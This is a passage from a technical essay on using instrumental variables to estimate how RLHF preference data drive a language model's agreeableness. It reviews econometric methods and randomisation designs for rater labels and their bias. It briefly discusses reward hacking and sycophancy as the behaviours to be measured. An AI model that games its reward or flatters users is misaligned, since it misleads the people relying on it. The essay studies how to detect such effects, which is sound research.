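Now drop the assumption that the instructions change nothing else. Suppose they also make raters favour shorter answers, as in the earlier example. Let e be the size of this direct path to behaviour:

$$y_t = a\,d_t + e\,z_t + u_t$$

In the sequential loop, the flip now changes y by ac + e and still changes d by c, so

$$\text{estimate} \;\to\; a + \frac{e}{c}$$

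With c at 0.1 and e at 0.05, the estimate is 1.0, twice the true effect of 0.5. The flip raises the agreement rate by 5 points through the lean and another 5 through length, but all 10 are counted as the effect of the lean in the calculation. More rounds make the estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to 0.5.

The same direct path causes a larger error when the instrument is weak, because the error is e divided by c. If the instructions shifted the lean by 30 points instead of 10, the error would fall from 0.50 to 0.17. Gentler instructions reduce the error only if they shrink e by a larger proportion than c. A negative e can hide the effect completely, since the estimate is zero when e is −0.05.

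Using an instrument can therefore produce a larger error than plain regression. When half of u persists, plain regression gives 0.71, an error of 0.21. With c at 0.1, the instrumental variable estimate has a larger error than that if the direct path is above about 2 points.

The formula is different when the analyst has only averages over many rounds. The direct path raises y, and feedback from y then raises d, so the estimate tends to (ac + e)/(c + be), or 0.71. The error is smaller only because the direct effect also inflates the measured shift in the data.

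In an RLHF pipeline, the "direct" path will often run through the preference data. The policy learns the raters' taste for short answers from the comparisons, but d doesn't record that taste. An analyst could avoid the violation by defining the cause as the whole dataset, but would then have no single number for the denominator and no effect per point of lean. Measuring length separately would again require a second instrument.

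Even if the exclusion restriction is false, comparing y between the two groups of rounds still gives the effect of the instructions through any route, because a coin flip decided which instructions each round used. Girard and Guyonvarch (2024) note in *Bridging Methodologies* that this comparison, called the intention-to-treat effect, needs random assignment but no exclusion restriction. A developer deciding whether to adopt the new instructions may need only this effect. The exclusion restriction matters to someone who wants to predict the effects of other changes in the data.

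### When the effect differs between runs

So far, a has been a single number, but the same shift in the data will probably change some policies more than others. In 1994, the economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist worked out what an instrument measures when effects vary.

Suppose a developer does 100 short training runs, flips a coin to choose between two sets of instructions for each, and classifies each run's data as leaning towards agreement or not. In some runs, the data would lean that way under either set of instructions, and in others under neither. Runs whose data lean towards agreement only under the favourable instructions are called compliers. There may also be defiers, whose data lean that way only under the other set. The monotonicity assumption is that there are no defiers, so the instrument never shifts a run's data in the wrong direction.

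Under monotonicity and the other assumptions, the estimate is the average effect among compliers, known as the local average treatment effect. The flip doesn't affect the other runs, so they don't contribute to the difference between the groups. In an invented example, the agreement-leaning data would raise the agreement rate by 10 points in 40 compliers and by 2 points in the other 60 runs. The estimate would be 10 points, while the average over all 100 runs would be 5.2.

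The analyst can't tell which individual runs are compliers, though Girard and Guyonvarch explain how to estimate their share and typical characteristics. They also warn about turning a graded cause into a yes-or-no one, as this example does. If the flip moves a run's lean without taking it across the dividing line, the estimate has the right sign but is too large.

With defiers, even the sign can be wrong. The estimate becomes

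$$(1+\lambda)\,\delta_C - \lambda\,\delta_D, \qquad \lambda = \frac{P(\text{defier})}{P(\text{complier}) - P(\text{defier})}$$

where δ_C and δ_D are the average effects among compliers and defiers. Suppose 40 per cent of runs are compliers with an effect of 4 points, and 20 per cent are defiers with an effect of 10 points. Then λ is 1 and the estimate is −2 points, although the agreement-leaning data raise agreement in both groups. If the two groups had the same average effect, defiers would cause no bias.

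This loop could plausibly produce defiers. Instructions to reward warmth might raise the data lean while the policy's responses are reserved, but lower it once they become fawning and raters notice. The same pipeline could then be a complier in early rounds and a defier in later ones. *When are time series predictions causal?* (2026) extends local effects to a single system observed over time, where the compliers are the periods in which the instrument changes the treatment. For a developer with one long-running pipeline, the estimate would be an average over the rounds in which the flip changed the data.

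The data lean is really a continuous quantity, like a price. Angrist, Graddy and Imbens (2000), in *The Interpretation of Instrumental Variables Estimators in Simultaneous Equations Models*, extended the local-effect result to two-way systems with continuous causes, using the fish market as their example. In the terms used here, let d₀ and d₁ be the lean a run would end up with under each result of the coin, after any feedback, and let y′(s) be the slope of its behaviour at lean s. The estimate is

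$$\int \omega(s)\; \text{E}\left[\,y'(s) \mid d_0 \le s \le d_1\right]\, ds$$

At each level s, this averages the slope over the runs whose lean the flip moves past s. The weight ω(s) is proportional to the share of such runs. A level gets no weight if the flip moves no runs past it, and runs that move further count at more levels. *Non-Parametric Demand Analysis with an Application to the Demand for Fish* (Angrist, Graddy and Imbens, 1995), an earlier version of the paper, describes such estimates as "essentially local and context-specific".

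How local these estimates are depends on how curved the relation between data and behaviour is, and it can be very curved. In the earlier flattery example, a policy at the ideal solution with β at 0.1 flatters 50 per cent of the time when the flattering answer wins half its comparisons. At a win rate of 55 per cent it flatters 88 per cent of the time, and at 60 per cent, 98 per cent. An instrument that moved the win rate from 50 to 55 per cent would give an effect of 7.6 percentage points of flattery per point of win rate. One that moved it from 60 to 70 per cent would give about 0.17, because the policy already flatters almost all the time. Both instruments could be valid. The contrast should be milder in real training, but an estimate from one range of d may still be a poor guide to the effect in another.

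Feedback affects the weights too. Masten (2015), in *Random Coefficients on Endogenous Variables in Simultaneous Equations Models*, keeps the equations linear and lets a and b vary from one system to another. Two-stage least squares then gives an average of a in which each system has a weight proportional to

$$\frac{c}{1-ab}$$

The estimate is a weighted average of a that gives the most weight to systems with the strongest self-reinforcing loops. Suppose half of a developer's projects have an a of 0.2 and half an a of 0.8, with b at 0.8 and the same c in all of them. The average a is 0.5, but the estimate is 0.62. If ab comes close enough to 1 often enough, the weighted average doesn't exist, and the estimate may not converge as the sample grows.

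Keeping a separate record for each round avoids this particular weighting. In the sequential loop, feedback has no time to act within the round of the flip, so projects with the same c get equal weight and the estimate is 0.5. The effects in later rounds also need to be measured directly, because putting the averages of a and b into a/(1 − ab) gives a long-run effect of 0.83, but the two groups' actual long-run effects average 1.23. Adding up the measured effects round by round gives the correct average of 1.23.

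Economists disagree about how useful a local effect is. James Heckman objected in 1996 that it describes a group nobody can observe, which made its value for evaluating policies "questionable". Imbens replied to later critics that it is often the best available answer, and that researchers should report it separately from any extrapolation to a wider population. Girard and Guyonvarch conclude that its relevance depends on the decision being made. If a developer is considering whether to use the instrument's instructions in similar projects, the compliers are the relevant runs. A developer who wants to know what effect a different vendor's raters would have needs evidence that the effect doesn't vary much, and could get some by comparing estimates from several instruments that affect different runs.

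## Have instruments worked in other systems that generate their own data?

Researchers have proposed instruments for delivery bonuses, university admissions and search engines, where an algorithm's decisions change the data it later receives. In simulations, these instruments mostly recover the right answer. But nearly all of this work estimates how a model's outputs affect the world, whereas the one-round effect a measures how the data affects the model.

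### How a measurement error grows in a loop

Li, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity*, give the example of a platform that pays bonuses to its delivery riders. Each month the platform sees its number of active users, S, and chooses a bonus strength, A. The true payoff is

$$mSA - \tfrac{1}{2}A^2$$

where m is the effectiveness of bonuses and the second term is their cost. The best choice is A = mS. But riders on strong bonuses also press customers for good ratings, so the payoff that the platform measures is too high by kA² on average.

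Suppose the platform follows the rule A = pS and knows the cost term. It adds the cost back to the measured payoff and regresses the result on SA. Because A = pS, the error kA² equals kp times SA, so the estimated effect of the bonuses includes this error and equals m + kp.

The platform then adopts that estimate as its new p, collects more data and estimates again. If m is 0.25 and k is 0.5, a platform that starts with the correct rule gets 0.375, then 0.438, then 0.469. The estimates stop rising at the value x for which x = m + kx, so

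$$x = \frac{m}{1-k}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{km}{1-k}$$

Li and colleagues call this reinforcement bias. When k is 0.1, the bias is 0.028, slightly more than the 0.025 that a single regression under the correct rule would give. When k is 0.5, the bias is 0.25, twice what a single regression would give at that k. The bias is larger if bonuses also attract users in later months, reaching 0.36 in the most extreme case Li and colleagues calculate.

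Collecting more data doesn't expose the error, because a platform that uses 0.5 will keep estimating 0.5. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call a model performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces, even if a different model would do better once deployed. They compare such models to echo chambers.

Ordinary exploration doesn't help either. A platform that tried bonuses at random would learn how the measured payoff depends on the bonus, but that payoff is the wrong quantity to maximise. The formulas above imply that a platform maximising it would choose A = mS/(1 − 2k). With k at 0.1, p would be 0.31, further from the correct 0.25 than the loop's 0.28.

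### Putting an instrument inside the learning rule

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose adapts Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the total future reward from each action in each situation. The estimate is a weighted sum of features φ, such as S, A and SA. After each action the algorithm computes a gap, δ. This is the reward it just received plus the best it expects from the next situation (discounted for the delay), minus what it had predicted. It then adjusts the weights w, with a learning rate α:

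$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\,\phi(S,A)$$

The weights settle where δφ averages zero. If the error in the measured reward is correlated with the features, they settle in the wrong place. IV-Q-learning replaces the features in this step with a prediction of them from the instrument z:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\,\hat\phi(z)$$

A second regression, updated alongside the first, makes the prediction, as in the first stage of two-stage least squares. If z is unrelated to the error, the error no longer biases the weights. Because the system has memory, z must also not affect the next situation except through the current situation and action.

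Li and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where the bonus was the sum of two random parts. Only the second part inflated the measured payoff, so the first could serve as the instrument. When a reward next period counted for 85 per cent as much as one now, the average error in the recommended bonus was at most 0.004. When it counted for 95 per cent and the bonuses used to collect data were far from the best ones, the average error rose to as much as 0.05, and 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the right answer only 65 to 74 per cent of the time. A variant that improves its data-collecting policy as it learns kept that share at 95 to 97 per cent.

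The result depends heavily on the bonus having two parts. In the original example, the error depends on the whole bonus, so almost anything that shifts the bonus also shifts the error, and the exclusion restriction fails. Raters who overrate agreeable answers would cause the same problem. Randomly making answers more agreeable changes the raters' error along with the behaviour, so it can't identify the answers' true value. An instrument can correct a flawed reward only if it changes behaviour without changing the reward's error.

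Li and colleagues also applied the method to real data on 5,666 share buybacks by 1,195 American firms between 1996 and 2020. The instrument was whether a firm's earnings per share would have fallen just short of analysts' forecasts without the buyback, since firms in that position are more likely to buy back shares. They fed these past cases to the algorithm as though they were arriving in real time. This shows that the method can be run on real records. But no firm acted on the algorithm's recommendations, so it doesn't test the correction in a system where the recommendations affect later data.

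Two related lines of work use instruments without this kind of learning rule. According to Li and colleagues, Nambiar and others (2019) used randomised price experiments to build instruments for a seller whose demand model was wrong. In *Statistical Estimation of Confounded Linear MDPs*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022) estimate how a new policy would perform from old records where an unrecorded factor affected both actions and rewards. For example, doctors may give more expensive treatments to wealthier patients, who also tend to do better. Lu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of records if the instrument moves the actions in enough different ways. All their data are collected before the analysis begins, so the algorithm does not affect the data it learns from.

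### When the scoring rule is the instrument

When a university admits students by formula, applicants have a reason to work on whatever the formula rewards. In *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2022) use applicants' response to the formula to find out which school results improve college grades. A plain regression can't show this because a student's background affects both school results and college grades.

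In their model, the university announces how much weight it gives to school grades and test scores. Applicants see the weights and put in effort to raise their predicted college grade. The burden of effort grows with its square, so applicants put in effort in proportion to the weights. The weights therefore shift applicants' results, and they can serve as an instrument if the university chooses them without regard to applicants' backgrounds and they affect college grades only through the recorded results. As an invented example, suppose a higher weight on school grades raises those grades by 0.2 points and later college grades by 0.1. Each additional point in school grades then raises college grades by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 points.

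The university can use past changes to its formula or make small random ones. For random changes, Harris and colleagues prove a limit on the error that is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2\sqrt{T}}$$

where σ² is the variance of each weight and T is the number of applicants. Halving the typical size of the changes therefore means that the university needs 16 times as many applicants for the same guarantee.

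Harris and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 simulated applicants, based on real data from 1,000 students. They set the true effect on college grades at 0.5 for school grades and zero for SAT scores. Ordinary regression gave a false estimate that 100 extra SAT points raise the college grade average by about 0.05, and adding applicants didn't remove the error. The instrumental estimate approached the true values. But the simulated applicants behaved exactly as the theory assumes. They knew the formula, responded rationally, and had college grades that depended linearly on their results. Harris and colleagues say users of the method would have to check such assumptions in each setting.

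The instrument fails if people also respond in ways that nobody records. Harris and colleagues think an earlier model by Shavit and others suits car insurance better than their own does. Drivers may react to a pricing formula by changing unrecorded habits that affect their safety, and the formula would then influence accidents through those habits too.

### Could a reward model play that part?

In RLHF, the reward model is a scoring rule like the university's formula. The policy adapts to it, and raters later judge the result. A deployed reward model shifts the policy's behaviour, but it isn't independent of the policy in the way the formula can be independent of new applicants. Developers fit the reward model to comparisons of the policy's own earlier answers, and Munos and colleagues showed that the fit depends on which policy wrote them. If the base model tends to agree with people, that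 tendency can affect both the reward model and the next policy.

A developer could get around this by adding a small random bonus or penalty for agreement after fitting the reward model. Because the random part would be independent of everything earlier, the developer could use it to help estimate the feedback coefficient b, by comparing its effect on the next round's data lean with its effect on the policy's agreement rate. For this to work, the altered reward model must not also determine which responses the raters see, as it does in some pipelines. The policy also must not change in other ways that affect the raters' choices, such as becoming wordier, which is the counterpart of the drivers' unrecorded habits.

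Estimating a this way is harder because the reward model comes after the data in each round. The random change could act as an instrument only for the following round's data. If a share r of behaviour carries over to the next policy, the change also reaches that policy directly, and the sequential equations give

$$\text{estimate} \;\to\; a + \frac{r}{b}$$

With the invented values used earlier (a = 0.5, b = 0.8, r = 0.5), the estimate is 1.125, more than twice the true effect. The extra term disappears if each policy restarts from the original model, as in some of Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

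### Adding noise to a search engine's predictions

The closest match to the RLHF loop is in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, a Google paper by Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013). It considers a classifier that predicts whether a search result is news, partly from how often people click on it. If the search engine features results that score highly, more people click on them, and their scores rise again. Today's and tomorrow's scores would be strongly correlated even without this feedback, so the correlation isn't evidence of feedback.

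Their solution is to add a small random number to each prediction before any other part of the system can use it. If tomorrow's prediction is related to today's random number, the only explanation is feedback. The slope of one on the other measures its strength, and with n predictions the standard error is roughly

$$\frac{\text{natural spread of the predictions}}{\text{spread of the noise} \times \sqrt{n}}$$

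With 50,000 predictions, noise of 0.1 and a natural spread of 1 (an invented figure), the standard error is about 0.045. The analyst can reduce it by first subtracting the part of tomorrow's prediction that today's unaltered prediction explains.

The method doesn't require knowing how the feedback travels, which is useful in a company where many teams' models feed into each other. But the raw predictions must be kept secret, because the noise can't be used to trace feedback from any use of them. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) discusses a similar case, in which an advertising team uses another team's predictions of which searches are commercial, and the team that makes the predictions must release only the noisy version.

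Adding more noise makes the feedback easier to estimate but the predictions less accurate. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* simulates 52 weekly rounds of 100,000 predictions each, in which the analyst estimates the feedback and subtracts it. A noise standard deviation of 0.7 was about right. At 0.1 the correction was erratic, while at 1.3 the early predictions were poor and the later ones gained little.

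Neither test used real feedback. For their pilot study, Wager and colleagues added simulated feedback to historical logs from a working search-engine classifier, using about half a dozen rules. Encouragingly, the estimate recovered the general shape of the feedback even though the rules broke one of the method's assumptions.

Random changes to a policy's agreeableness would reveal b in much the same way, but they would not reveal a. Google's classifier had fixed, known weights, so the researchers already knew how a change in its inputs would affect its predictions. In RLHF, the corresponding step is training a new policy, and the developer wants to find out what effect that has.

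### When a prediction changes the outcome

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when past records are enough to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the borrower's circumstances.

Records of a bank's predictions and its borrowers' outcomes usually aren't enough to tell whether the predictions affect the outcomes. Suppose the outcome is px + qŷ, where x is some fact about the borrower and ŷ is the bank's prediction. If the bank always predicts 2x, the outcome is (p + 2q)x. If the outcome rises by 3 for each unit of x, then p could be 3 and q could be 0, or both could be 1. The prediction has no effect in the first case and accounts for two-thirds of the rise in the second.

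Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that any of three features can break the tie:

- **Randomised predictions.** If similar borrowers get different predictions by chance, their outcomes show the effect. The results extend only to predictions that the old model had some chance of making.
- **Overparameterised predictors.** If the prediction is 2x + x² while the direct effect of x is a straight line, any curve in the outcomes must come from the prediction.
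- **Discrete predictions.** If the bank only labels people as safe or risky, borrowers just either side of the cut-off are nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes there reflects the label.

The second and third come at a price. Both assume that the prediction's effect simply adds to the direct effect, and the second also assumes that the direct effect is simpler than the prediction rule. (Without additivity, a cut-off still reveals the effect close to it.)

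The team checked these results on census data with simulated effects of prediction. When predictions followed a fixed linear rule, using them as an input made forecasts under a new rule worse. When the rule included noise, curvature or rounding, using them made the forecasts about as accurate as those of a model trained under the new rule. A little noise was enough, although that experiment used 200,000 records.

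Language models have the randomness because they sample their responses. The other two features are less promising. "Overparameterised" here means more complicated than the direct effect, and a large network doesn't guarantee that, since a prompt's direct effect on a rater's choice may be complicated too. A filter that drops comparisons below some score creates a cut-off, but the comparisons on either side of it don't have separate outcomes the way borrowers do, because every surviving comparison helps train the same policy. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' main results assume that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person's outcome, and training on pooled data completely violates the equivalent assumption.

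### Has anyone tried this on a language model?

The nearest thing to an example is a proposal in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) to use instruments against reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without giving people what they want. A reward model may favour long or confident answers because those features accompanied good content in its training data. Fokoué suggests assigning response templates at random, so that an answer's format doesn't depend on its content, and then dividing the template's effect on preference by its effect on the response.

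Random templates seem unlikely to work as an instrument for answer quality. To isolate the effect of quality, a template has to change the quality of the answer and affect preferences in no other way. A template that changes only the format has no effect on quality, so the instrumental variables estimate, which divides the template's effect on preferences by its effect on quality, is undefined. The template can also affect preferences directly, for example if raters like bullet points. Random templates would still be useful in an ordinary experiment that shows raters the same content in different formats to measure how much format affects their preferences.

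Fokoué's own simulation doesn't test the idea. It contains a hidden factor that makes good answers longer, and ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53 when its true effect on preference is zero. To correct for this, Fokoué uses double machine learning, which adjusts for recorded variables and uses no instrument. The simulation also has no loop, because no retrained policy writes new answers for people to rate.

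A limited search found no studies that apply an instrument to a loop between preference data and a language model. Work on other systems isn't quite a substitute, as the last column of the table shows.

| Work | What varies at random, or nearly so | Route that must be closed | Effect estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One part of the bonus | From that part to the measurement error | Bonuses on true reward |
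| Harris and colleagues | Weights in the admissions formula | From the formula to college grades through unrecorded behaviour | School results on college grades |
| Wager and colleagues | Noise added to each prediction | Any use of the raw prediction by other systems | Today's prediction on tomorrow's |
| Mendler-Dünner and colleagues | The prediction itself | None, if the inputs are on record | Predictions on outcomes |
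| Fokoué (untested) | Response template | From format to preference | Responses on ratings |

None of these is the effect of training data on the trained model. The researchers had little reason to estimate that effect, because their models were mostly regressions or simple classifiers, which they could refit on different data, often in seconds, to see how the model changed. Refitting a language model requires another expensive training run, and the results vary by chance. A developer who wants to estimate *a* with an instrument therefore needs something that randomly shifts the preference data, and none of the systems above provides a tested example.

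## Which deliberate randomisations satisfy the exclusion restriction?

A developer controls nearly every step in collecting preference data and can randomise most of them, including who rates, which responses they compare and which comparisons go into training. Randomising a step makes the instrument unrelated to the unobserved causes of behaviour, but it doesn't ensure that the instrument affects behaviour only through the data. Whether the instrument meets that condition depends partly on what counts as "the data".

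### One feature or the whole dataset

The exclusion restriction is easy to satisfy if the cause under study is the entire set of comparisons. Any randomisation that changes the comparisons and nothing else in the pipeline satisfies it, because a taste for short answers or a warm tone is then part of the dataset. But if a policy agrees with false claims 5 points more often after training on one dataset than on another, the developer learns only the effect of swapping those two datasets. They can't tell whether the difference came from agreeableness, brevity or something nobody measured, so the result is a poor guide to the effect of a third dataset.

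By contrast, an instrument for the data lean d must not change length, tone or any other feature of the data that affects the model, unless each feature it changes has its own instrument.

Features of text often vary together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, report a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction-following in the UltraFeedback dataset. They simulated raters who valued both and trained reward models on subsets with different correlations. Raising the correlation from zero to 0.9 barely affected accuracy on new pairs similar to the training data (69.3 against 67.6 per cent). On pairs where the two features favoured different responses, accuracy fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent. When two features usually appear together, it is harder to train a reward model to distinguish which one the raters liked. An instrument that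 changed only the raters' taste for agreement could therefore also change how the reward model scores short answers, if agreeable responses tend to be short.

The developer can reduce this problem by applying the instrument only to pairs of responses with about the same length, tone and detail. The pairs need not match in accuracy, because agreeing with a false claim makes a response less accurate. For the running example, it makes sense to treat that inaccuracy as part of agreeableness.

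### Leaving comparisons out

The simplest randomisation is to flip a coin for each comparison and train only on those that come up heads. This is valid for the whole dataset, provided that the omitted comparisons are not used anywhere else in the pipeline, but it is a very weak instrument for d. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 comparisons whose two responses differ in agreeableness, with a lean of 55 per cent. Keeping a random half of them typically moves the lean by only about 1.6 percentage points.

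Dropping comparisons according to which response won has a much larger effect. Suppose a coin flip determines, for each training run, whether to discard a third of the comparisons that the agreeable response won. In the example, discarding them lowers the lean from 55 to 45 per cent. It also shrinks the dataset by 183 comparisons, and dataset size can itself affect a policy, so the other runs should lose 183 relevant comparisons chosen at random.

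A harder problem is that agreeable responses often win for other reasons, such as being clearer or more polite. Discarding their wins also discards evidence that raters like clarity and politeness, so this instrument is acceptable for agreeableness alone only if the developer keeps the totals equal and discards matched pairs.

### Flipping labels

A computer can also alter the labels after the raters have finished, so that they have no chance to react. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and labels the rest by coin toss. A developer could do the same to a finished dataset by replacing a random share of all labels with coin tosses. Like the random labelling errors discussed earlier, this would weaken every preference the raters share, not just the one for agreement, so it is a valid way to study the whole dataset but a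 poor way to study one feature.

With good matching, targeted flips isolate the effect of agreeableness better than the other instruments considered here, because they contain little information about length or tone. In runs where the coin comes up heads, the computer takes relevant, matched pairs that the correcting response won and flips a random 20 per cent of them in favour of the agreeable response. If the agreeable response had won 50 per cent of the pairs, it now wins 60 per cent.

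These flips don't closely imitate a change in people's taste, though. Suppose the agreeable response would win half the time in one pair but only 5 per cent of the time in another, perhaps because it endorses something dangerous. If raters came to like agreement enough to raise the odds of choosing it by half, these chances would become 60 and 7 per cent, whereas flipping a fifth of the losses would make them 60 and 24 per cent. The flips reward agreement in cases where almost no real rater would, so the same rise in d may affect the policy differently. A developer with several ratings of each pair could concentrate the flips on the close ones.

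### Assigning raters who lean differently

Economists often use the chance assignment of cases to judges, doctors or officials. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains the method with patents. The US patent office assigns applications to examiners almost at random within each technical field, and some examiners grant patents more readily than others. A start-up's chance of getting a patent therefore depends partly on which examiner it happens to get, and researchers can use the examiner's leniency as an instrument for the patent's effect on later inventions. The exclusion restriction would fail if examiners also helped the firm in other ways, such as by giving it advice.

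Raters differ in how readily they choose the agreeable response, much as examiners differ in how readily they grant patents. But each patent application has its own outcome, while thousands of comparisons together produce one policy, so a vendor's usual rotation of raters within a project can't serve as the instrument. The developer has to assign groups of raters to whole training runs.

The safest design is to have both groups label the same pairs first, then toss a coin for each run to choose which group's labels train it. Raters can't respond to an assignment that hasn't happened yet, and the runs share the same prompts, responses and number of comparisons. For the whole dataset, the exclusion restriction holds as long as the labels don't leak into other parts of the pipeline.

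Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses from a common pool of 1,761 prompt-response pairs. A separate model had written the responses, so the models under training could not influence them. The team trained seven models with DPO on ratings from different social groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. So changing the raters can measurably change a model's behaviour, although the team did not divide these effects by the differences in the ratings, as an instrumental estimate would.

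Ali and colleagues also checked for side effects. The choice between men's and women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and the choice of group for emotional-awareness ratings had no significant effect on toxicity. They conclude that the effects are specific to each quality. But compared with no fine-tuning, training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as the 0.083 from training on emotional-awareness ratings. Labels about one quality can evidently change another, and the differences between groups may have been too small to detect the side effects.

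Changing the raters will usually violate the exclusion restriction if the treatment is agreeableness alone. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) models raters who each respond to a different subset of a text's features. If one rater cares about agreement and brevity and another about accuracy and brevity, swapping them changes the weight on accuracy as well as agreement.

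Asking raters what they value won't reveal all such differences. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings was response length, which the survey of their priorities had not asked about. A model built from these associations correctly predicted only 54.8 per cent of people's later choices between two responses from the same system, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Much of what influences raters therefore remains unmeasured, and two groups could differ in it.

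Demographic groups of raters may not differ in the intended way. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected judgements from 550 raters about how a model should act and found that the tendency to choose actions showing a given trait was consistent across nationality, age and gender. It would be better to group raters by their labels in a pilot, so that the groups differ in how often they pick the agreeable response but agree about length and tone.

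### Giving the same raters different instructions

Randomising the instructions avoids differences between groups of people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox et al., 2025) tested whether training people, showing them extra information or rewording the question could change the preferences they express. The tasks involved steering a vehicle around a simple grid, and none of the methods was meant to change what people wanted the vehicle to achieve. All three worked for at least one of the rules people were meant to follow, though rewording the question had significant effects only in some settings.

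The same paper describes earlier evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train a system. Instructions to reward agreement might make annotators guess at the developer's aims and change their other judgements too. The developer should measure how the instructions affect preferences about length, tone and accuracy before relying on them.

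When effects vary, instructions have an advantage over assignment to different people, because the monotonicity assumption from the discussion of compliers is hard to satisfy with different people. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain that it requires every examiner to rank all applications in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line. Examiners who weigh novelty and usefulness differently would violate it, as would raters who welcome agreement about politics but dislike it about medicine. Imbens, in *Rejoinder of "Instrumental Variables"* (2014), contrasts instruments based on officials' preferences with those that increase an incentive, for which monotonicity is plausible. An instruction to give more credit for agreement is closer to an incentive, although it could still backfire when responses are fawning.

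A weaker condition, "average monotonicity", is often enough. It requires the examiners who would grant a particular application to be more lenient, on average, than those who would refuse it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite evidence from panels of judges that disagreements about ranking are common but too mild to cause substantial bias. Nobody has comparable evidence for language-model raters.

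With many teams of raters, another bias can arise if the developer estimates each team's leniency from the same rounds that the analysis uses. The leniency estimate then includes some of the policy's own influence on the data, which moves the two-stage least squares result back towards that of the plain regression. As a rule of thumb, the share of the regression's bias that remains is about one divided by the expected first-stage F statistic, which measures how well the instruments predict the data. With an expected F of 5, about a fifth remains. If the rounds are independent, the developer can avoid this bias by calculating a team's leniency for each round from all the other rounds.

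### Redrawing responses, pairs and seeds

A policy samples its responses at random, so a developer could draw two sets of responses to the same prompts and toss a coin to decide which set the raters compare. The coin toss is a valid instrument for the whole dataset if the responses have no other use. It is not valid for agreeableness alone, because the two sets also differ in length, tone, evidence and everything else in the text. It would also be weak, because chance differences mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts.

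Random pairing randomises which two responses from a fixed pool the raters compare. It can shift the data lean considerably without changing what the reward model learns. In the earlier invented example, raters preferred agreement to a correction 60 per cent of the time and split evenly between agreement and a hedge. If the developer uses only these two kinds of pair and 80 per cent of the pairs contain a correction, d is 58 per cent. If 20 per cent contain a correction, d is 52 per cent.

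Given enough data, both mixes lead to the same reward model. It scores agreement 0.41 above correction and the same as a hedge, because those gaps fit the win rates exactly whatever the mix. The policy doesn't change either, so the estimate is zero, even though changing the raters' labels would change the policy's behaviour. The instrument changes d without changing what d is supposed to represent. Random pairing is therefore useful for comparing whole datasets, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest that the effects can be large, but it can't reliably identify the effect per point of lean.

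The reward model's training seed sets the starting values of the new final layer and the order of the training examples, so two seeds give two reward models from identical comparisons. The resulting policies may behave differently, but d does not change, so an estimate that divides by the change in d is undefined.

A developer could use the seed to study a later step, the effect of the reward model's scores on the policy. Even there, a new seed would probably change the scores for many features at once. The seed could also help estimate the feedback coefficient b, under the same conditions as a random bonus for agreement.

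### Leaks between the labels and the policy

Randomisation doesn't satisfy the exclusion restriction if the labels also affect the policy by a route that d is not meant to cover. The most obvious such route is direct fine-tuning. A pipeline might train a reward model on the comparisons and also use them for DPO, or fine-tune on the winning responses. The estimate then combines the effects of all these uses. It is suitable if the developer wants the total effect of the labels in that pipeline, but it won't predict their effect in a pipeline that uses them only to train a reward model.

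Raters who write their own prompts cause a more serious problem. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask specialised questions and also prefer answers full of technical detail, so changing the raters changes the prompts as well as the labels. The pair also simulated raters with different goals, some judging helpfulness and others harmlessness. When each goal came with its own kind of prompt, all three of their reward models predicted under 55 per cent of preferences correctly on tests that paired a goal with the other kind. Assigning prompts at random stops the choice of raters from affecting the prompts.

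Lambert credits the AI researcher John Schulman with asking whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, since this may encourage sycophancy. Separating the two jobs is awkward in longer conversations, which usually continue from the response the rater chose. Each choice can change the next prompt, so two groups that start with identical conversations soon have different ones. An experiment on agreeableness should therefore use only the first exchange, or conversations the developer has written in advance.

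Some raters also edit responses, and those edits may be used directly in fine-tuning. If raters from one vendor edit and those from another don't, the developer can compare raters only within each vendor. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) proposes a similar fallback for courts, called partial exclusion. It allows a judge's recorded characteristics to affect other parts of a sentence, as long as the judge's identity has no further effect.

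Validation data are easier to overlook. During training, developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and often keep the one that does best on held-out comparisons. If agreement-leaning raters labelled those comparisons, their labels make the developer more likely to keep a more agreeable checkpoint, even when the training data are the same. The developer should use one validation set for all runs, labelled by people outside the experiment, and use the same set to decide when to stop training the reward model and how strong to make the KL penalty.

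The last possible violation of the exclusion restriction arises only when the instrument is the random draw of responses. If the policy update reuses the responses that raters compared, the draw affects the update directly as well as through the comparisons. Drawing separate responses for the update, with a separate random seed, removes this direct effect.

### Two rater groups and an estimate of 0.5

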